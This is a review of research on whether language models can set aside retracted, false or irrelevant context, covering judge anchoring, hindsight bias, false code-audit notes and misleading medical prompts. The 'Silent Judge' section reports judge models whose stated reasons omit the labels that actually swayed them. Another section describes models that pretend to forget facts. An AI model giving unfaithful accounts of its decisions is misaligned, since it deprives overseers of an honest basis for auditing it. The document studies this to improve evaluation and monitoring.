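In a simple test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly perfectly when a value never changed, even in long texts, but its accuracy fell as the number of changes grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same item. A related test with conversations about preferences showed that the model hadn't lost the current value. When it answered with an old value, a probe of its final state still gave the current one an average probability of 85%.

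Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer that copies one of the values it has read. Each value gets a score for how well it matches the question, and the chance of copying it is proportional to e raised to that score. If the current value scores 2 and every old value scores 0, the current value has a weight of about 7.4 and each old one has a weight of 1. The model then copies the current value 88% of the time when there is one old value, but only 42% of the time when there are ten, even though the current value still has the highest score. By this reasoning, a plagiarism accusation that appears in ten documents would be harder to retract with one message than an accusation that appears once.

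The position of the old value also matters. In some of the conversations, the user remarked that an earlier preference was "no longer current". When the researchers moved this remark closer to the question and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 36.7% of its answers, up from 14.8%. A withdrawal that repeats the accusation just before the judge gives its score might have the same effect. GPT-4o, a stronger model, never gave an old value with the remark in either position. Restating the current value just before the question raised accuracy in all seven open models tested, in one case from 5% to 98%.

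To check that attention was causing the errors, the researchers increased the model's attention to the current value and reduced it for the old ones. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89% and corrected most old-value errors in five of the seven models. The method is more a test of the explanation than a practical remedy, because a program first had to identify which value was current.

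Newer models handle simple histories well. With 256 old values, GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 32 of them with old values. But Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels between 16 slots, and asked which parcel was now in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, although nine of Opus's 22 failures came from running out of space to answer. Both models got all 40 right when they received only the final contents of the slots. These logs are harder than one withdrawn note because each move depends on the moves before it. The errors therefore reflect difficulty in working out the current state as well as the influence of old text.

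Two other studies found the same kind of interference. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) report that accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of outdated values grew, even when the current values came right before the question. Telling models to ignore the earlier input helped little. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that earlier information disrupted memory for later information more than the reverse in all 39 models they tested. Over 97% of wrong answers came with no sign of doubt, so asking a model whether it is sure may not reveal that it used the wrong version.

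### Don't think of a white bear

A retraction gives the model new information to use, while an instruction to disregard only tells it what to avoid, and the model may have to keep track of something to avoid it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people have this problem. In a 1987 experiment, he and his colleagues asked participants not to think about a white bear and found that trying not to could make the thought more prominent. According to Wegner's theory of ironic processes, part of the mind has to keep checking for the forbidden thought, which keeps it easy to recall. The effect should be worse when a person is busy with something else.

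Researchers disagree about whether language models show this rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that said "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that the forbidden word generally became more likely straight after the ban, though GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no rebound.

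But their main results measure the rebound against the same ban followed by the longest stretch of other text. A word that has just appeared is often more likely to appear again than one that last appeared a thousand tokens ago, whether or not it was banned. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe a scene, such as an arctic landscape. They told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or said nothing about bears. Probes detected the concept most strongly when the model had to include it, somewhat less when it had to leave it out, and far less when the prompt didn't mention it. A full rebound would have made the concept most detectable when it was banned. The concept remained detectable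 even when the ban only described it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", so the forbidden words can't be the whole reason it was detectable.

The model obeyed the ban and never used the forbidden words, but its descriptions were still closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than those it wrote without any ban, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Though small, this kind of effect matters for a judge model, which could follow an order not to mention a plagiarism note and still grade a little more harshly.

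Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured more directly how common rebound is. Using 2,500 questions with one-word answers, Rana compared how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was to give the natural answer with and without an instruction not to use that word. The ban made the word more likely in 27% of the cases where the model broke the rule and 13% of those where it obeyed, or about 16% of all the questions. In most violations, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. The model broke the rule most often, 44% of the time, when it had been almost certain to use the word without the ban.

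Training a model to withhold information doesn't necessarily remove it. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues trained models to reply, on request, that they had forgotten certain facts. The models still formed the answer internally and switched to "forgot" only in the final layer, which the researchers call pretending to forget. Withholding is enough for some purposes. Sklansky argues that jurors don't have to forget evidence to leave it out of their reasons, and a judge model could likewise retain an accusation without letting it affect the score.

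### A plan instead of a ban

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how a visible answer influences a model's reasoning, not just whether the model repeats the answer. They gave a model questions with their answers and had it write out the reasoning from each question to its answer. Developers use such reasoning to train other models, which won't have the answers, so it should depend on the given answer as little as possible.

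Their main measure asks how much easier it is to predict each next token of the reasoning when the answer is visible:

dependence = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

On a rescaled version of this measure, reasoning written without special instructions scored 47.5. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the reasoning shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but its dependence on the answer rose to 52.5, and to 52.7 with a stricter instruction. Checking only for shared words would have wrongly suggested that the instruction helped.

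A plan worked better. The model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any results, and then wrote reasoning to fit it. Dependence fell to 33.3, even though the answer was visible throughout. Peng and colleagues think the ban made the model monitor its text for the answer, as in Wegner's theory, while the plan gave it something else to follow. The scores fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't measure monitoring directly.

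The answers in this experiment were meant to be good, and the model was forbidden only to reveal them, not to be influenced by them. A teacher who tells a judge model to disregard a plagiarism note is asking it not to be influenced by the note. The closest equivalent of the plan would be a list of steps for marking the essay, such as checking whether each paragraph supports the thesis, which the judge would follow without having to think about the note.

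## Telling an AI judge to ignore what it has seen

The easiest way to correct a judge model is to add a sentence telling it to disregard something, because this doesn't require deleting text from its context or checking whether the text is true. One large experiment on judge models tested whether such a sentence reduces anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number the estimator has just seen, even when the number is uninformative. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

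Anchors can appear in a judge model's context during ordinary work. Some systems send a text back for revision until a judge gives it a passing score, and the previous score may still be in the context when the judge reads the new version. Kapetanovic and colleagues modelled their experiment on such a system.

### A random earlier score

The researchers set 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and answering factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer to each task, under instructions to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers used these same answers throughout. Eight judge models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In each call, the judge received the answer alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with a fuller note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from between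 0 and 3.99. They ran every combination of judge, answer, note and temperature setting 100 times, making 192,000 calls and getting 185,271 usable scores.

The table shows how the fuller note changed each judge's verdicts, compared with no note at all.

| Judge model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
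| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, scores fell by more than the choice of tasks could easily explain, though only just for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B. Model size was a poor predictor of the change, since scores changed most for the smallest of the three Llama models and least for the middle one. The kind of task mattered more. Scores fell by an average of only 0.05 for code review, but by about 0.3 for the other three kinds.

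The drop in scores can't be due only to good answers starting near the top of the scale, where they have little room to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 60 pairings of judge and answer with a clean average between 3.0 and 4.5. The note lowered the score in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23.

It is less clear that the earlier score itself lowered the ratings. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when the note called it a revision, and 4.36 with a fuller note that added an earlier score and an attempt number. For this piece, it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, although an anchor typically has a stronger effect the further away it is. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so perhaps the judge was reacting to being told that someone had already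 rejected the text. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

Nor was the judge being foolish. It had no way of knowing that the score was random, and a real rejection by an earlier judge would be some evidence of a flaw. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran an experiment that bears on this, with newer models and questions of fact. Each question came with a number that was 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. Sometimes the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and sometimes as coming from a reliable reference source. Jhang measured the pull as follows:

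anchoring index = (ln estimate after the high number − ln estimate after the low number) ÷ (ln high number − ln low number)

An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means that estimates moved as far as the numbers did. GPT-6.1 Sol had an index of −0.03 for random numbers and 0.43 for the same numbers from a reliable source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.02 and 0.49. These models knew many of the answers already, which would protect them from any anchor, but that can't be why they ignored the random numbers, because they moved a long way when the source sounded reliable. (Two weaker open models gave answers too erratic to show whether they were anchored.)

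So some current models can disregard a number if the prompt makes clear from the start that it is worthless. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't give their judges this information, and the warning they tried next didn't include it either.

### What the warning changed

The warning told the judge to score the answer solely on the criteria and to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, which it said were there for tracking. It didn't say that the earlier score was wrong. Jurors set evidence aside more readily when they have a reason to think it worthless, and the fact that a score is there for tracking is a weak reason to think that.

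The numerical test used GPT-4.1 and the single summary discussed earlier. The researchers also tried a prompt that made the judge analyse the summary one criterion at a time before scoring it. The last column shows how much the judge's score rose for each extra point in the earlier score.

| Prompt | No note | With note | Difference | Rise per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
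| With the warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |

In the four-arm comparison, the warning raised both scores but didn't narrow the gap between them. It did change how the judge used the earlier score, as the last column shows. With the ordinary prompt, a summary with a higher earlier score got a higher new one. A straight line fitted to those results puts the drop in the new score at about 0.8 points for an earlier score of 1.0 and only about 0.05 for an earlier score of 3.9. With the warning, the drop was about 0.46 points whatever the earlier score was. The judge had stopped using the number but was still marking the summary down for having a note at all. A summary that had narrowly failed the first time would have been better off without the warning.

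That result could also mislead an experimenter who tested for anchoring in the usual way, by comparing high anchors with low ones. The warned judge gave the same score after both, so the test would have found no anchoring. The missing 0.457 shows up only in a comparison with the arm that had no note.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried the warning on a task with known right answers. They used 441 cases from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns, each labelled by people as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had labelled 219 of the cases correctly. For each of those 219, the researchers picked a wrong label and presented it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier verdict.

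Without the warning, this planted label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had got right without the label, 17 changed to the planted label. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the planted label, so the average loss was zero. But 7 of the 163 cases that the warned judge had got right without the label still changed to the planted label. Because the total stayed at 163, at least seven other cases must have changed from wrong to right. Each arm was run only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The average loss with the warning could plausibly be as much as five points.

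The older model had got the other 222 cases wrong. For these, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the older model's actual label to see how often GPT-4.1 would correct the mistake.

| Prompt | Mistakes corrected, no earlier label | Mistakes corrected, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| With the warning | 29.7% | 22.5% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 36.9% | 22.5% |

The wrong label prevented about half of the corrections with the ordinary prompt and about a quarter with the warning. The warned judge corrected 29.7% of mistakes when it hadn't seen the label and 22.5% when it had. The choice of baseline matters here too, because comparing that 22.5% with the ordinary prompt's 21.6% without the label would wrongly suggest that the warning removed the label's effect.

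Step-by-step analysis did not reliably fix the problem. On the summary, it increased the note's effect by about half and nearly doubled the number's influence. On the 219 cases that the older model had got right, it lowered accuracy to 68.0% even without a planted label, and when a label was planted, 20 of the 149 correct verdicts changed to match it. It did help GPT-4.1 find the older model's mistakes, but seeing the wrong label still prevented about two fifths of those corrections. Lou and Sun had similarly found that neither reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor fully protected GPT-4 and Gemini from its influence on estimation tasks.

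All these tests of remedies used one judge model, GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models, and the numerical part used only one text. The tests show that a warning can fail, and that the same warning can work well on one task and badly on another, but they can't show how a warning will work with a different model.

### Knowing how it turned out

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a problem for any evaluator that must judge a decision by what was known at the time. Suppose a monitor is reviewing a command that an agent ran, and the log shows that the command later wiped a database. If the monitor has to decide whether the command looked dangerous beforehand, it must set aside the outcome, which can't be retracted because it is true.

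Jhang tested whether recent models can ignore what they have seen when told to, though the models were making forecasts, not reviewing work. The test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely an outcome was from the situation alone. In separate calls, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened and asked what it would have predicted. Half of these prompts also included an instruction to ignore the outcome. Each call started with a fresh context, so the model couldn't copy its earlier forecast.

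The table shows how far the retrospective answers were from the original forecasts, in percentage points. A positive number indicates hindsight bias. The last column is the sum of two of Jhang's results, the shift with the instruction and the change when the instruction was left out.

| Model | Shift with the order | Shift without the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
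| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

The order to ignore the outcome removed shifts of nearly 50 points in three models. Shifts that large don't look like bias, and these models were more likely answering whether the event had happened. Another part of the experiment supports this reading. When Jhang disclosed the outcome and then repeated the original question, GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100%, and gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B averaged over 90%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort averaged only about 75%, so they seem to have still treated it as a request for a forecast. The order made little difference to these two. For the others, it may have helped mainly by making clear which question to answer.

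This is still useful, because an evaluator that misunderstands what it is judging will give wrong verdicts, and one sentence prevented that misunderstanding. But for the same reason, the result is weaker evidence than it seems about whether a model can suppress the influence of something it knows.

When the models were told to judge from the situation alone, five of the six results were below zero, which suggests a slight overcorrection. Jhang had planned to test for hindsight bias, not its opposite, but the gaps for Claude, GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Gemini settings are larger than chance would easily produce. The study had no arm in which the models got this instruction without seeing an outcome, so it is unclear whether they compensated too much for the outcome or whether the wording of the instruction lowers forecasts by itself. The results are also averages of signed differences, so errors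 in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

The answer format also affected the results. Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and took their weighted average. When told to ignore what it had seen, gpt-oss-120b showed a hindsight bias of 6.2 points in this format, but none when it gave a single number. The bias of Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort went from −4.0 points with a single number to +0.5 with the weighted average. A developer who has tested an instruction with one answer format would need to test it again after changing the format.

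### Models as jurors

The natural next step would be to repeat the jury experiments with language models. A researcher could give a model the murder trial with the wiretapped call and vary the judge's reason for excluding the call. If the model, like the students, convicted more often when the police had no warrant than when the recording was inaudible, it would be weighing the evidence instead of following the instruction.

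*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) has much of the setup needed to test whether an AI judge can ignore what it has seen. Wu had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, using 12 juror profiles with different backgrounds and political views. The models decided each case with and without a statement from the defendant, for a total of 432,000 verdicts. But the statement was proper evidence, and Wu never told the models to disregard it, so the study measures only how much added testimony changes a verdict.

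The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. The verdicts that changed often went in opposite directions. With Kimi K2.5, the statement led to a milder verdict in 15.9% of cases and a harsher one in 16.3%. The average change in severity was only 0.14 on a 15-point scale, although nearly a third of the verdicts had changed. A version of this test with excluded evidence would therefore have to count individual changes. It would also need repeat runs without any statement, since some of the changes may be due to chance.

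Role-play makes the results harder to interpret, because a model playing a 28-year-old law firm assistant from Chicago is meant to behave as that person would, and people often fail to disregard what they have heard. If the simulated juror kept using an excluded recording, the model could be accurately imitating this human weakness, and it might do better when asked to judge as itself.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

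Judge models usually give a reason with their verdict, and an auditor might hope to use it to tell whether an instruction worked. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested how much such reasons reveal. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the researchers added invented labels, which for example dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950. They then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

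GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. Labels naming a human, an expert or a language model as the author also affected choices. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons, which instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. An old date might be a fair reason to doubt a scientific explanation, but a judge that relied on the date should have given it as a reason.

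*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives some of the more telling results. The swing is the difference in how often the judge chose the first text before and after the swap. For ethnicity, a negative swing would favour the author labelled white.

| Judge | Material | Label | Swing (percentage points) | Reasons that mention the label |
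|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | stories | date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | stories | education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | factual answers | date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | factual answers | ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Most judges hardly ever mentioned the labels that influenced their choices. Gemma and Qwen were exceptions on factual answers, where they often cited the date or the author's education and were still swayed by them. Both judges also mentioned ethnicity often, but it barely changed their choices on net, though this figure could hide changes in opposite directions. On average, judges mentioned a label in 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% for stories, where the labels had more influence.

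The prompt may have led some judges not to mention the labels. It asked for a choice and then for a brief explanation of why that text was better, so judges had already committed to a choice when they explained it, and they were asked about the text's merits rather than what had influenced them. A prompt that asked directly about outside influences might get more mentions, although the ethnicity results suggest that some would be false alarms. The judges also had no instruction to ignore the labels. Such an instruction might make a judge less likely to mention a label without making it less likely to use it, as happened when Peng and colleagues told a model not to reveal an answer.

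### Reading the reasoning instead

The reasoning a model writes before it answers may be more revealing than the explanation it gives afterwards. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the two. The misled models were answering multiple-choice questions, not judging anything, but a second model then acted as a monitor and tried to detect that something had misled them.

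The researchers added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. The assertion misled the models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the invented evidence. The figures were 62% and 43% for gpt-oss-120b, and 73% and 63% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to a patient raised it by only 4.

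The two open models mentioned the false sentence far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. On a subset of 1,153 questions, their reasoning mentioned it in 81% to 98% of cases. In the final answers, the small DeepSeek model mentioned the bare assertion 27% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 7%. GPT-5.4 mentioned it in 13% of its final answers, but OpenAI doesn't release the model's full reasoning for comparison.

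When a final answer didn't mention the false assertion, the model had usually followed it (61% to 88% of cases), whereas it had followed the invented evidence in only 2% to 15% of the answers that didn't mention that evidence. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of misleading text to expect therefore can't tell whether an answer that doesn't mention it is a good sign or a bad one.

Reasoning that never mentions a false sentence can still carry its influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such passages from the small DeepSeek model, all from cases where it had picked the planted answer. They cut each passage off at various points, added the first part to the same question without the false sentence, and let the model finish. If the model still tended to choose the planted answer, the reasoning must have been leading it there. With invented evidence, the probability of the planted answer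 typically reached one half once about a third of the reasoning was included. With the assertion, it took nearly three quarters, though some of that delay may be because models commonly settle on an answer late. Deleting a false note from a judge model's context could therefore leave much of the damage in place if the reasoning written under its influence remains.

The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, which is smaller and weaker than the two models it monitored. It read either the reasoning or the final answer, but not the false sentence or the correct answer, and rated how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of clean decisions. At that threshold, it caught 46% of the misled decisions from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and 78% when its prompt also included guidance on the typical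 signs of misled reasoning. From final answers, it caught at most 18% without this guidance and 32% with it. The researchers wrote the guidance after studying the same data, so it would probably help less on new cases.

A catch rate of 78% is less impressive when misled decisions are rare. If 100 of 10,000 decisions were misled, the monitor would catch 78 of them and raise 495 false alarms on the rest, so about one alarm in seven would be real. If the monitor could read only the final answers, its best catch rate would be 32%, and about one alarm in 16 would be real.

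If a judge's explanation mentions a plagiarism note that the judge was supposed to disregard, the verdict is worth rechecking, even though the note may have made no difference. An auditor learns very little from an explanation that doesn't mention the note. Access to the judge's full reasoning would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the note changed the score. The only way to find out is to score the essay again without the note, several times if the score is close to the pass mark.

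## Refuting a false claim with evidence

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning that told the judge to disregard an earlier score but gave no evidence that the score was wrong. A refutation includes such evidence. Corrections to news stories worked better on people when they replaced the false account with a true one, and an AI evaluator might likewise give up a claim more readily if it is told why the claim is false. Computer code is a good place to test this, because a model that audits a program can check claims about the program against the code.

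In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models whether short units of a program, called functions, contained a security flaw. Each C or C++ function came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. A typical fix adds a missing check, such as making sure a number is not negative before the program uses it as a position in a list. A good auditor flags only the flawed version.

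In most conditions the auditor also had notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, the notes listed the checks that protected it and any that were missing. Liu and Gao built the analyser themselves, so they could vary the notes while leaving the code unchanged. An auditor received one of the following:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations near the fix
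- only true notes about other operations
- for a flawed version, a false assurance that the missing check was there
- for a fixed version, a false alarm that a check was missing

The auditor could disprove the false notes by reading the function. According to one note, the program checked a number on line 12, but line 12 was `return -1;`, which only exits the function.

Liu and Gao measured the harm from false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations, rather than with the clean baseline, in which the auditor has no notes. Both kinds of notes direct the auditor to the same part of the code, so any difference in its verdicts should come from whether the notes are true.

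### Assurances accepted, alarms checked

DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model found the flaw in 75% of 83 flawed functions when given true notes, and in 64% when given false assurances. The researchers later tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

False alarms did no significant harm to any of the 11 model configurations. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. When a note wrongly reported a missing check, the model tended to go to the relevant line, find the check and conclude that the code was safe.

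A model that flags almost every function can't become much more suspicious, so false alarms might look harmless for that reason alone. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in its own direction, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms

If models followed both kinds equally, the asymmetry would be zero. It averaged 0.16 across the seven new models, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.24. The researchers had written down their prediction of an asymmetry before running those models.

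They call the pattern asymmetric scrutiny. In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. A report that a check is present gives the model less reason to look for it than a report that it is missing. The prompt had described the analysis as exact for the function's code, which gave an auditor some reason to trust the notes, but that description also applied to the alarms, which the model did check.

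When Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate call and asked it to check each one, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances. It still did worse on flawed functions, catching every false claim for 36 of the 57, compared with 48 of the 57 fixed functions. Finding a check in the code is probably easier than establishing that there isn't one.

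Models also fail to use this ability in other tasks. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models which correct a false premise when asked about it directly often don't correct it when it is part of a routine request. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges assessed proposed solutions to puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. In at least 89% of their wrong approvals, the judges had accepted the proposed rule without testing it on the remaining puzzle.

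Checking a claim helps only if the claim is specific. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told models only that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. This changed how readily the models flagged code, but made them no better at telling flawed code from sound code. Unlike a claim about a specific line, such a verdict doesn't show the model where to look.

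### From warnings to separate checks

Liu and Gao next looked for a way to protect the auditor from false assurances while keeping any benefit of the true notes. In the best of their first four attempts, they replaced each statement that a check was in place with a note that the tool had reported the check and that the auditor should verify it. The share of flaws that deepseek-chat found rose from 64% to 82%, which looked like a decisive success.

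The researchers had picked this wording because it did best on those functions, so part of its success could have been luck. On new functions, it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. False assurances also did less harm on the new functions, so there was less harm to undo, but the first result had still exaggerated the benefit.

In another attempt, whenever a note cited a line of code, the researchers printed the text of that line next to the citation. For example, a false note about a check on line 12 now included that line's actual text, `return -1;`. This made no difference to detection, even though the contradicting line now appeared in the context twice, once in the code and once in the note.

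Liu and Gao then moved the checking out of the audit. A separate call received the function and the list of claims, marked each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quoted the line it based that verdict on. The auditor received the results. They tried four versions on a further set of functions that they used for developing remedies.

| What the auditor did or received | Change in flaws found after false assurances (points) |
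|---|---|
| Notes with the refuted claims withheld | +6 |
| Notes with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code | +13 |
| A verdict without notes, then a second one with them | +5 |
| A verdict without notes, then a second one with the refuted claims listed | +6 |

Listing the refuted claims worked better than withholding them, though the difference was only about seven functions. The auditor received each refuted claim under a heading that marked it as contradicted by the code, with an instruction not to rely on it, but did not receive the quoted lines. Telling the auditor that a contradiction existed and leaving it to find the evidence in the code therefore seems to have worked, although printing the contradictory line without comment had failed.

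People also seem to need to be told directly that a claim is false. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), when a model disagreed with a false statement, English and German readers reliably moved towards the truth only if the model explicitly refuted it.

After the rewording failed, Liu and Gao set their hypotheses, made no further changes to the version that listed refuted claims, and ran it once on 300 new pairs of functions. After false assurances, deepseek-chat found 66% of the flaws with the refutations and 54% without them. With the refutations, it found 23 flaws that it had otherwise missed and missed six that it had otherwise found, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). Its accuracy with true notes did not change.

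The second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). With true notes, the share of flaws it found fell by 5 points, which could also be chance. The test therefore supports the remedy for one of two models, neither of which is among the strongest available.

Stronger models may need similar help. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on whether to pursue sales leads. In 31 cases with contradictory information, a persuasive pitch misled every model at least 87% of the time. A procedure for basing the decision on the evidence recovered 81% to 90% of the cases. These rates are imprecise because there were so few cases, but the failure is clearly not limited to weak models.

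Adding a separate step is not enough alone. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence on each side in a fresh context before labelling it as supporting a claim, refuting it or conflicting. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the listing step removed 17 one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence but added 11 false reports of conflict where the evidence pointed one way. The judge became more likely to report a conflict but no better at recognising one. The check against the code was more useful because it separated true assurances from false ones.

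### Better than the clean baseline

On the functions in the successful test, deepseek-chat found about 60% of the flaws with true notes and 54% with false assurances, a gap that could be due to chance. Oddly, the refutations raised detection to 66%, a gain about twice the size of that gap.

This comparison also lacks a baseline without notes, because Liu and Gao ran that arm only on their first set of functions. On that set, deepseek-chat's detection rate was about 6 points higher with true notes about the relevant operations than with no notes, and 11 points lower with false assurances than with true notes. This suggests that false assurances lowered detection by only about 5 points relative to no notes, and that the rest of the loss came from not having the true notes. These figures are rough, since the two comparisons cover slightly different functions and the benefit of true notes could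 be due to chance. But deleting every assurance from the false notes didn't improve detection, and it should have if the assurances were causing most of the loss.

If true notes also made a 6-point difference in the final test, the clean baseline would be about 54%. The residue after refutation would then be +12 points, in the opposite direction from the false assurances. Here the auditor had moved closer to the truth, though in another setting such a residue might suggest overcorrection.

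The likely reason is that the refutations contained new information. Liu and Gao had placed the false assurances at the operations the fix concerned. An auditor told that the code contradicts the claim "this number is checked" also learns that the check is missing, which is often the flaw itself. A real analyser's mistakes would not match the locations of the flaws so closely, and refuting a false claim about a harmless operation would help the auditor much less.

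Something similar could happen with the essay. Suppose the judge would give it 4.2 without any note, taking off a little because the conclusion seems suspiciously polished. The office then withdraws its plagiarism note and supplies a new search that finds no match. The judge now has better evidence of the student's honesty than it had before the note, so a score of 4.3 might be fair.

A score of 4.3 would not prove that the accusation had stopped influencing the judge, because the search result could be masking remaining suspicion. Only the clean-plus-correction arm, in which the judge gets the search result without the accusation, would show whether this had happened.

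The equivalent test for code would be to tell an auditor that a particular check is missing without first giving it the false assurance. Liu and Gao didn't run this test, so their results can't show whether a refuted assurance still has some influence. They did find that the verification step left accuracy unchanged when the notes were true, which makes it less likely that the step simply made the auditor more suspicious. Someone who wants to find security flaws can prefer 66% to 54% without knowing the explanation, but it matters to a student who wants a withdrawn accusation to count for nothing.

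### When the correction comes

An evaluator may already have started reasoning from a false claim when the refutation arrives. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing on models that were solving maths problems, not judging. They added false equations to 400 questions and looked at the questions each model could answer without the false equations. Even when the prompt told the models to correct any misinformation, the models did so accurately less than half the time.

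The researchers then wrote a true correction directly into the reasoning of three small Llama models. The table shows the results when the correction came in the first step. The last column is the residual fraction, the share of the original loss that remained.

| Model | Accuracy without false equations | With false equations | With false equations and an immediate correction | Residual fraction |
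|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 70.7% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 77.2% | 0.22 |

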